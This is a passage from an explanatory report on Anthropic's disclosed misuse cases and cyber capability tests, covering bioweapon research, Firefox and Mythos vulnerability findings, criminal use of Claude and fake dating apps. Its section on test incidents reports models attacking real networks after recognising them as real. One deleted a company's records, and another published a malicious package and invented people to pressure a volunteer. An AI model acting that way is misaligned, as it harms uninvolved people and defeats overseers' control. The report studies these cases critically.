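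The help did not always come from weak models. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus, in about an hour. The request came through a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The classifiers allowed the request because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

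The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins in state-supported programmes, mostly with medical aims such as new painkillers. One told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and a viral protein vague in official progress reports. Anthropic's classifiers rarely intervened in either case. The company had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons capable of mass harm, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds.

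Press reports made the cases sound closer to an attack than the evidence supports. Volz wrote in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* of several "potential plots", but also reported that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Anthropic said it banned the accounts in the last two cases because they were used from an unsupported region, which it could do without showing that the work was dangerous.

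Anthropic wrote that the cases showed that state institutions "of concern" support significant dual-use research and routinely get around the company's controls, but that they were not evidence of an imminent biological threat aided by Claude. It had also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

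That is a reasonable reading, but without a comparison group the evidence of uplift is thin. The scientists' intentions are also hard to establish, and the scientists themselves may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gave the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

The cases led Anthropic to argue that classifiers are not enough, because they can block questions about known dangers but cannot detect a scientist's purpose. The company had already restricted a wide range of dual-use biology questions on Claude Fable 5, because it was no longer certain that its newest models would be of little use to a sophisticated weapons researcher. It now proposed to offer the most advanced biological abilities only through trusted-access programmes, which check who users are and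 where they work. It also wanted to retain data so that investigators could look for patterns across a user's past conversations.

Trusted access would make anonymous accounts and resellers much less useful, since a reseller could not easily pass off a dozen strangers as one approved scientist. It would not establish a user's purpose, because a real institution can have a hidden programme, and a Biopreparat scientist could have supplied genuine credentials. Retaining data would help with that, but would take some privacy from researchers with unpublished work. Neither measure affects what people can do with another company's model.

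Checks also need to be rigorous, and Anthropic's own record on this is poor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described the company's admission, in a 2026 risk report, that about 50,000 contract workers had used Claude with its biological safeguards switched off. The same setting stopped the system from recording suspicious exchanges for review. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the workers, and the company acknowledged that before April 2026 a hostile actor could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

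## Tests of Claude's hacking ability and what was published about them

In its biology trials, the red team mostly had to grade written plans. It can test hacking more directly, because Claude can attempt an entire attack on a practice network and the testers can see whether it got in. The most common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, where a competitor searches a deliberately insecure system for hidden text called a flag. In other tests, Claude has to find vulnerabilities (flaws that weaken a program's security) or write exploits (programs that take advantage of those flaws).

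### Contests and simulated attacks in 2025

In March 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude's hacking ability had gone from the level of a high school student to that of an undergraduate in about a year. At the start of that year Claude solved fewer than a quarter of the challenges in a public set written for high school contests, and by the end it solved nearly all of them. On Cybench, a harder set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the challenges within five attempts, compared with about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. Anthropic also wrote new challenges to make sure Claude had not learned the answers in training.

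Real attacks take many steps across many machines, so Anthropic worked with Carnegie Mellon University to test Claude on simulated networks of about 50 computers. Claude could not complete an attack there alone. It succeeded when researchers gave it Incalmo, a set of tools that let it work with simple instructions, and it carried out an attack much like a well-known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. Testing Claude only without these tools would therefore have understated what a skilled attacker could do with it.

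These scores don't show how Claude compares with people, so the red team entered it in seven contests between February and June 2025. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes the contests.

| Contest | Type | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, qualifier | Defending a network | 10th of 28 teams |
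| PicoCTF | Capture the flag, for high school students | 297th of 10,460 teams; 32 of 41 challenges |
| HackTheBox AI vs Human | Capture the flag, open to enthusiasts | 30th of 161 teams; 19 of 20 challenges |
| Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, regional | Defending a network | 6th of 9 teams |
| PlaidCTF | Capture the flag, expert level | No challenges solved |
| DEF CON qualifier | Capture the flag, expert level | No challenges solved |
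| Airbnb | Capture the flag, for technology companies | 39th of about 180 teams; 15 of 30 challenges |

Anthropic wrote that Claude often placed in the top 25%, which it did in three of the seven contests. Claude solved nothing in the two hardest, though neither did about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reported that the results had surprised the red team's hackers.

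Claude was fastest on the easier problems. In the Airbnb contest it solved 13 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place, but solved only two more in the next two days. At HackTheBox it started 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving into a new apartment. Once running, it kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes. Several copies of Claude were working at once, an advantage an attacker could also pay for.

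The two defensive contests are harder to interpret. In the qualifier, the organisers' attackers attacked Claude less aggressively than the human teams. In the regional round, Claude didn't have to protect physical devices such as security cameras. Claude failed in ways that no person would. One server showed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged on, and the pictures of fish filled Claude's working memory until it lost track of its task. In the qualifier, Claude eventually stopped defending its network and wrote philosophical reflections on security.

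Anthropic also hired the security firm Pattern Labs to test Claude 4, and published a summary of the results, *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4*, in July 2025. The tests ranged from single challenges to whole simulated networks. Opus 4 was better than earlier Claude models at finding vulnerabilities and carrying out attacks with many steps, and it changed its approach when one failed. It still lost track of long plans when it met unexpected obstacles. The summary omits the scores, which are in Pattern Labs' full report.

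That summer Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, had Claude Sonnet 4 attack a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. The aim was to help defenders, who can check whether a repair has worked by quickly replaying a known attack. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, PNNL estimated that Claude cut the time needed to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours. When a tool PNNL had supplied failed, Claude found another way to do the same thing. The time saved may be less than these figures suggest, because the "several weeks" was an estimate and PNNL's staff had first built software to turn plain instructions into sequences of actions.

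By October the company was also training Claude to help defenders. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat Opus 4.1, the company's best model two months earlier, at finding vulnerabilities in code.

### The search for flaws in Firefox

By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved nearly every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. The red team wanted a harder test and chose Firefox, a web browser with hundreds of millions of users and some of the most thoroughly tested code in the world.

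The team first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find old flaws in old versions of Firefox. It found a high percentage of them, but some may have been in its training data. The team therefore asked for flaws in the current version that nobody had reported. As Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) described in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, Claude reported the first after 20 minutes. Three researchers confirmed it before telling Mozilla, which makes the browser. By the time they had filed the report, Claude had found 50 more ways to make Firefox crash. Mozilla then encouraged the team to send everything in bulk.

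In two weeks the team scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports. These included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities fixed in 2025. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported that Mozilla had fixed more than 100 of the bugs. So most of the reports described real defects, though only about one in five described a security flaw. This is better evidence than a benchmark score, because Mozilla knew the code, set the severity ratings itself and spent its own time fixing the bugs.

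Claude was much worse at exploiting the flaws. The team ran several hundred attempts at a cost of about $4,000, and only two produced a working exploit. Both worked only in a test version of the browser with some protections removed. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that defenders had the advantage for the moment, but thought this was unlikely to last very long.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

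On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The red team gave the technical evidence in a long post by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. The company said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance.

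One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem.

The red team worried less about the number of flaws than about what the model could do with them. In a post the following month, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained that a main reason for restricting the model was its ability to turn vulnerabilities into exploits and combine those exploits into complete attacks. Opus 4.6 had rarely managed even to turn Firefox vulnerabilities into exploits.

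Anthropic instead gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined at the launch, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

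The plan was to let defenders repair their software before attackers obtained a similar model. But a published fix can also help attackers. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that the fix shows where the flaw was, while many devices go without it for some time. Finding thousands of flaws quickly therefore helps only to the extent that people install the updates.

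At launch, outsiders could check only a small part of the claim. Anthropic published details of some flaws that developers had already fixed. For many others it published a hash, a short code calculated from a document, so that once the details came out anyone could confirm that Anthropic had written them down in April. A hash doesn't show that a flaw is real, so Anthropic relied on contracted human reviewers to check that, and they had checked 198 reports. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reported that the reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of those reports. That is a good result, but the sample was small compared with the thousands of flaws Anthropic had announced.

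### How outsiders judged the claims

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI had also built a simulated company network. Capturing it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

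AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI did not claim more than this because the simulation had no defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site. These results confirm an improvement over earlier models, but they don't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected bank.

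Mozilla again provided the strongest confirmation of the model's bug-finding. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quoted Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of the model. The total included weaknesses that an attacker could have used only in combination with others, and Mozilla had built special software to help the model search and check its results. Human researchers could not have matched the model's speed, but Mozilla said it had seen no bug that an elite researcher could not have found, as reported in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

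Some security companies disputed how special the model was. Vidoc Security reported that publicly available models could reproduce some of the published findings or make headway on them, and argued that restricting Mythos Preview made little sense. This is a fair challenge to the policy, but anyone replicating a finding already knows there is a flaw to find. The model may have found nearly all the flaws unaided, but Xint, another vendor, stressed that 21 experienced researchers on the red team had chosen the targets, designed the search and managed the output.

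Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had tested Mythos Preview alongside other leading models, and its results help to reconcile these views. The other models found a fair number of the same bugs but usually stopped there, while Mythos Preview also combined minor flaws and proved that the combination worked. Good supporting software can narrow this gap. IAPS noted in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that researchers had already used older models to produce sophisticated exploits in hours.

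The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's main reason for caution, but it gives the company less support on how long caution could keep the ability from others. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later performed at a similar level on AISI's cyber tests.

Anthropic has since moved from a short list of partners to a system of checks on users. In October 2026 it opened three levels of access that security professionals can apply for, and placed the Glasswing members in one of them. It takes the same approach with its newest models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against hacking, and organisations working in cybersecurity can apply for Mythos.

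### Tests that reached real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which Claude attacked real networks during tests of its hacking ability. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), the firm that built the environment.

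Anthropic has not said which of its teams launched the tests. They were part of the routine cyber evaluations the company runs before releasing a model, and the disclosure appeared under the Frontier Red Team label. So the red team was probably involved, but the published accounts don't show that it was in charge.

In the most damaging case, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. In four runs, the model broke into the real company's systems. Each time, it recognised that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it realised the target was real.

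Anthropic's first explanation was mostly operational. It said Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that it was in a simulation, and the company was somewhat reassured that its most recent model had stopped. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, called the incidents "less impressive" than OpenAI's a week earlier, in which the models had broken out of a closed environment.

Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. It disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also revealed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records from the real company, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July.

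Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its test and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when given unmistakable proof. Anthropic now described two failures in the model itself: biased reasoning, in which it interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. The research model's good behaviour may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

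Anthropic traced part of the problem to its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. It released the other, which employees found much more usable, and now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake. In a simulated repeat of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

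Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gave a milder account. It said such incidents had occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the firm's advanced simulations. Models from several of its customers had attacked the company with the shared name, whose security was so weak that most leading models could easily exploit it. Irregular didn't think this revealed anything notable about a particular model. That is reasonable for this case, but it doesn't explain the behavior of Mythos 5, which worked for hours to publish its package despite repeated signs that the internet was real.

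AISI had a separate incident with the same model in late July, during testing in which it had deliberately allowed internet access so that models could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the task. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

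AISI ran Mythos 5 in 43 tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35, so the number of tests alone does not explain the difference between the models. But most of the 17 actions came from one agent's continuous effort, so they are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. AISI found no resulting harm, and admitted that it had not watched the tests closely enough as they ran.

A follow-up in October did not settle why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed on whether the improvement in newer models came from better training or from their ability to tell when they were being evaluated. If the models behaved better because they could tell, the fall from 80% to 30% may not carry over to real systems.

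Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models while it made changes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, state which systems the model may touch, and monitor the test as it runs. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents with access to transcripts and staff. METR's findings should carry more weight than Anthropic's, since Anthropic has already had to correct its account once.

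### The cryptography notice of December 2026

In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the two companies said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods, which left outsiders almost nothing to test. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers.

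*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. This is valuable support because the agency has expertise and no product to sell. But readers still have to trust the agency, because they have no calculation they can repeat. When Mozilla confirmed the Firefox flaws, anyone could at least examine the repairs.

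The seriousness of the weakness is harder to judge. It might make an attack slightly easier but still impossible in practice, or put one within reach of a government. Without knowing the algorithm or the resources an attack would need, an outside cryptographer can't tell which is true, or test the assurance that there is no immediate threat. The Financial Times did report, according to Bloomingbit, that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

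Both companies moved up their own switch to the post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. These decisions suggest that people who know the details take them seriously, although the companies had already planned to switch.

There is a good case for secrecy here. Mozilla could send a fix to Firefox users within weeks, but replacing a cryptographic method across banks, phones and government systems takes years, and attackers could use a published attack throughout that time. The notice also gives organisations enough information to act, because they can adopt the newer standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones.

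According to Digg, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. In their statement, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The two companies had just made their discoveries separately, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. For that reason she opposed slowing the research, though she supported careful disclosure.

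## Extortion and fraud

In mid-2025, around the time the red team was entering Claude in hacking contests, a criminal was using it against real organisations. This is the first case in Anthropic's August 2025 misuse report. Most of the other nine cases also involve people trying to make money, by selling malicious software, taking jobs under false names or helping others commit fraud.

### One operator and 17 organisations

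The criminal, whom Anthropic labels GTG-2002, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands as well as write code. According to Anthropic, the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The stolen data included social security numbers, bank details, patient records and export-controlled documents from a defence contractor. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files rather than locking them, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more.

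Claude took part in every stage. It checked thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal get into networks and collect passwords, wrote malicious software and sorted the stolen records. It then wrote ransom notes that quoted the victims' finances and named the regulators who might punish them for the breach. The notes gave victims two or three days to pay.

According to Anthropic, Claude made several decisions that a criminal would normally make. Claude chose how to get into a network and which data to take. It used a victim's financial records to work out how much to demand and decided which threats would put the most pressure on that victim. It also drew up plans comparing ways to profit from a theft, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling the data or blackmailing individuals named in it.

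The person set the purpose and the terms. They gave Claude a file of standing instructions that covered their preferred methods and how to rank targets. The file falsely described the work as authorised security testing. In its summary of the case, Anthropic wrote that Claude "was allowed" to make tactical and strategic decisions, which implies that the person could have overruled it. Anthropic does not say how often they did so, or who approved the final demands.

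Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", in an interview quoted by OODA Loop. Anthropic describes a smaller role for Claude at some stages. It says Claude gave guidance and support in real time during the break-ins, so the person may have done some of that work. Claude had more independence in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported that November.

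The ransom note, profit plan and instruction file printed in the report are illustrations written by Anthropic's investigators, so readers can't use them to tell how much Claude did. Using illustrations keeps victims' data and working instructions out of print, but it also stops outsiders from judging how good Claude's choices were. Whether it was shrewd to base a ransom on a victim's finances depends on whether anyone paid, which Gizmodo noted was unclear.

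Klein also said that one person could now do what had previously needed a team. The figure of 17 organisations in a month makes this plausible, but it does not directly measure skill. The criminal was looking for any organisation with weak defences, so the total depended partly on how many systems Claude could check. In 2026 Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an established data-theft and extortion collective, were using Claude.

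Anthropic did not name the extortionist's country. Gizmodo reported Klein's view that the campaign appeared to come from one individual outside the United States. The illustrative instruction file has Claude communicate in Russian, and the label GTG-2002 starts with the digit that Anthropic gave to Russian groups in its 2026 report, but neither detail amounts to an attribution.

### A ransomware seller with basic skills

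The extortionist knew enough about hacking to give Claude a list of preferred methods. By contrast, GTG-5004, a ransomware seller based in the United Kingdom, apparently could not have made their own product without Claude. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. From at least January 2025, GTG-5004 advertised theirs on criminal forums for $400, or $800 with tools for managing victims. For $1,200 they offered a separate product to help malicious programs evade antivirus software. They claimed the products were only for education and research.

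Anthropic concluded that without Claude, the seller could not have written or fixed the difficult parts of the ransomware, such as the encryption. Criminals with few technical skills could already buy ransomware from people who knew how to make it. If Anthropic is right, the people who make it no longer need those skills either.

Like the other uplift estimates, this is a judgement based on the seller's conversations with Claude. In another case in the report, a Russian-speaking developer knew the inner workings of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Heavy use of Claude therefore doesn't prove that someone lacks skill. The seller's apparent inability to fix faults is better evidence of a lack of skill.

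Anthropic did not report that anyone had bought the ransomware or been attacked with it. By contrast, samples of the Russian-speaking developer's software appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, within two hours of Claude writing the code. They came from Russia, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, which Anthropic took as a sign that the software might already be in use, though some of the uploads could have been the developer's own tests.

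### North Korean workers in remote jobs

North Korea was placing workers in remote technology jobs under false names years before language models were available. Their wages help the government evade sanctions and pay for weapons. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* says the scheme is also meant to steal data.

The workers used Claude to invent careers, write applications, prepare for interviews and get through coding tests. Once hired, they used it to do the work. Anthropic found that about 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job, so Claude seems to have mattered more for keeping jobs than for getting them. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of use, and preparing for interviews only 10%.

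Claude wrote the workers' emails and explained office customs. In sample questions Anthropic wrote to illustrate the case, a worker asks what a smiley face means and how to use Outlook. Claude also supplied technical skill, which Anthropic argued had removed the main limit on the scheme. North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, but now people who could not write basic code were holding engineering jobs.

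Anthropic saw people who were apparently employed as engineers asking very basic questions. But it published no figures on the number of workers before and after they had AI, so it could not show that the scheme had grown. It inferred, but did not report observing, that each worker could now "likely" hold several jobs at once.

It is also uncertain who employed the workers. In its summary, Anthropic presented their jobs at Fortune 500 companies as one of its own findings, but in the full report it attributed that detail to public reporting.

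North Korean hackers also pose as employers and send software developers coding tests that contain malware. On 22 October 2024, people whom Anthropic linked to this campaign opened four Claude accounts. Automated checks immediately banned two, and the hackers abandoned the others without sending Claude any messages. The safeguards worked, but the campaign continued without Claude, and outside researchers later counted more than 140 victims.

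### Services for other fraudsters

The last four cases in the August report concern fraud, and three of them involve services for other people to use. In the fourth, a member of a Russian-speaking hacking forum used Claude to go through data that malware had stolen from people's computers. Claude sorted the websites each victim visited and built a profile of their interests and habits. A person could do this for a few victims, but doing it for thousands would be very slow.

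A Spanish-speaking criminal used Claude Code to maintain and improve an invitation-only shop that checked stolen credit cards and resold them. Anthropic thought the engineering would typically have required a team of skilled developers. The operator already had technical ability, so Claude mainly increased how much one person could build and maintain.

Anthropic gives almost no information about the false-identity service. It says that someone launched a working service with Claude's help, but its account of the methods, the impact and the operator repeats the card-shop entry word for word, even describing the operator as running a card business. This looks like an editing mistake, and it means readers can't tell what Claude contributed.

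The romance-scam service was a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users. It offered several AI models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. A scammer could ask it for a compliment or a reply suited to a particular stage of the scam, while other models made pictures for the fake profile. The bot's messages were mostly in Chinese, and it supported scams targeting people in the United States, Japan and Korea.

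The biggest change was in the language of the messages. Awkward phrasing used to be a common warning sign of a romance scam, but the bot let people write persuasively in a language they barely knew, although someone still had to run each conversation.

### The dating apps of 2026

The September 2026 report describes a larger and more automated deception. Anthropic found that an app studio in China, which it labels GTG-15001, had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. The studio advertised the apps as fully human and targeted people in the United States. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most about 95 per person.

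About three-quarters of the profiles that users saw were AI personas. The rest belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They did what Claude couldn't, such as appearing on a live call. For some messages, they tapped one of three replies suggested by a smaller model from another company.

虎嗅网's *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, argues that this division of labour reduces the staff needed for deception. One person can keep up only a few relationships in a day. The studio left the long conversations to AI and brought in people only when a user wanted proof, so a small staff could support thousands of false identities. On these apps, a video call was no longer good evidence that the person in the messages was real, because the studio had staff available to take the call.

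Users got a limited number of matches and messages and had to buy virtual coins for more. The studio's software invented likes and profile visits to encourage them to stay, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), from another Chinese news outlet, 凤凰网科技, compared the scheme to a scam recently discussed on the Chinese internet, in which invented women keep men chatting so that they keep paying.

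Claude hardly ever broke character. The studio's instructions resembled those of a legitimate companion app, which also gives Claude a name and a personality for friendly or romantic conversation. Users of a legitimate app know they are talking to a machine, but the studio advertised every profile as human. That promise and the coin purchases, which users made elsewhere in the app, didn't appear in the conversation, so a safeguard that checked one exchange at a time would have found little to flag.

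That explanation is incomplete. The studio told Claude never to reveal that it was automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. A legitimate app might also want its characters to stay in role, but a user who asks for a video call may well believe they are talking to a person. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and Claude recognised the harm in its private reasoning but stayed in character.

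Hierarchical summarisation was better suited to this case because thousands of characters followed the same sequence of stages. But the studio spread its work over many throwaway accounts, most of which it obtained through resellers in China. Anthropic banned the accounts and gave Apple and Google details of the apps, but did not say whether they had removed the apps.

Anthropic called the operation a much larger "cousin" of the 2025 Telegram bot. It was certainly more automated, because Claude ran the conversations instead of drafting messages for someone to send. The scale is harder to compare, because the bot's 10,000 monthly users were customers, many of them presumably scammers, while the 25,000 people on the dating apps were targets. If each of the bot's users had written to three people, the bot would have reached more people than the apps did in those two weeks.

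### Losses, victims and length of operation

In all these cases, Anthropic published much more about what the offenders did with Claude than about what happened to their victims.

| Case | Money | Victims | Length of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign | Size of demands, but no payments | At least 17 organisations, unnamed | 17 organisations in the latest month; total length not given |
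| Ransomware seller | Prices, but no sales | None reported | Active since at least January 2025 |
| North Korean workers | FBI estimate for the whole scheme | Employers not named or counted | Not given |
| Romance-scam bot | Not given | Number of users, but not of people targeted | Not given |
| Stolen-card shop | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| False-identity service | Not given | Not given | Not given |
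| Dating apps | Not given | At least 25,000 people contacted | Two weeks observed; total length not given |

The only estimate of money actually gained comes from the FBI, which says North Korea earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year from its remote workers. This figure covers the entire scheme, including workers who never used Claude. Anthropic may not have known the amounts gained in the other cases, since the payments took place outside Claude. But its descriptions of impact can easily give the impression that it measured the damage.

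Press accounts differ on how long the extortion campaign lasted, which matters because an operation's length can show how long the safeguards failed to stop it. Security Boulevard dated the campaign to July 2025, while Gizmodo reported that it had lasted more than three months. Both could be partly right, since Anthropic counted only the victims from the latest month. If Gizmodo is correct, the total number of victims may be well above 17.

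The August report describes a case of suspected spying in which a Chinese group used Claude for nine months in attacks on Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems. Claude helped with 12 of the 14 tactics then listed in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the non-profit MITRE. Anthropic's investigators found the group by searching for it themselves, so the automated systems may have missed it for most of that time.

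### Outside evidence and doubts

No victim or police force appears to have publicly confirmed the extortion campaign. News coverage relied on Anthropic, and some of it strengthened the company's claims. Anthropic had written that the campaign "potentially" affected 17 organisations, but Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) described a hacker using Claude Code to extort at least 17 companies. The consumer group Public Citizen did the same in *AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree Shows Why Regulation Cannot Wait*. It also called the defence documents classified, though Anthropic had described them only as export-controlled.

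Industry analysts mostly accepted the August report. Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware* treated it as proof that criminals were using AI to direct attacks, often without human involvement. Constellation Research's *Anthropic* (2025) described the company's openness as earning it credibility with business customers. In Germany, heise online's *Threat report* noted how bluntly the company described the harm done with its own product. That bluntness makes the report more believable, but none of these reactions involved checking the cases.

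Kevin Beaumont, a security expert, was more critical. He called Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report odd and added, "Their prior one was, too." He complained that Anthropic had again left out indicators of compromise and suspected that the company did not want anyone to challenge its account, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

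His complaint is fair for the extortion case. Anthropic gave technical indicators to the authorities and selected partners but published none, so other security firms could not check their own records for the same attacker. It is less fair for the August report as a whole, because Anthropic printed the ransomware seller's website and email address and the name of the Telegram bot, which outsiders could look up.

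Outside sources also support some of the cases. The FBI had independently described the North Korean scheme, and Anthropic found the romance bot through a lead from an independent researcher. Both sources confirm that the activity existed, but not how much Claude contributed to it.

The details of the dating-app case had less support. The day after Anthropic published it, 凤凰网科技 pointed out that nobody had independently verified the findings, and that Anthropic had not named the studio or mentioned any complaints to the police. In October, CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) took its title from a quote by someone who had found the personas convincing. This supports Anthropic's account of how the deception worked, but not its figures.

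Other organisations have seen the same kind of fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published seven months before Anthropic's account of the apps, describes a fake dating agency run from Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers wrote some messages themselves with ChatGPT and left others to a chatbot. They then pressed their targets to complete tasks that required large payments, according to *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026). Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found little use of generative AI in the romance scams it examined for a public report in 2025, but it has since seen scammers increasingly use AI to write messages and create detailed false identities.

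## The espionage campaign reported in November 2025

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used Claude Code to spy on companies and governments. The group tried to break into roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a "handful" of cases. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. The company believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack that an AI had carried out largely without human intervention.

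Security experts argued about whether an AI model could do this in 2025, and about whether Anthropic had proved that Claude did. It has since become much easier to believe that AI models have this ability, but little independent evidence about this campaign has appeared.

### How the campaign worked

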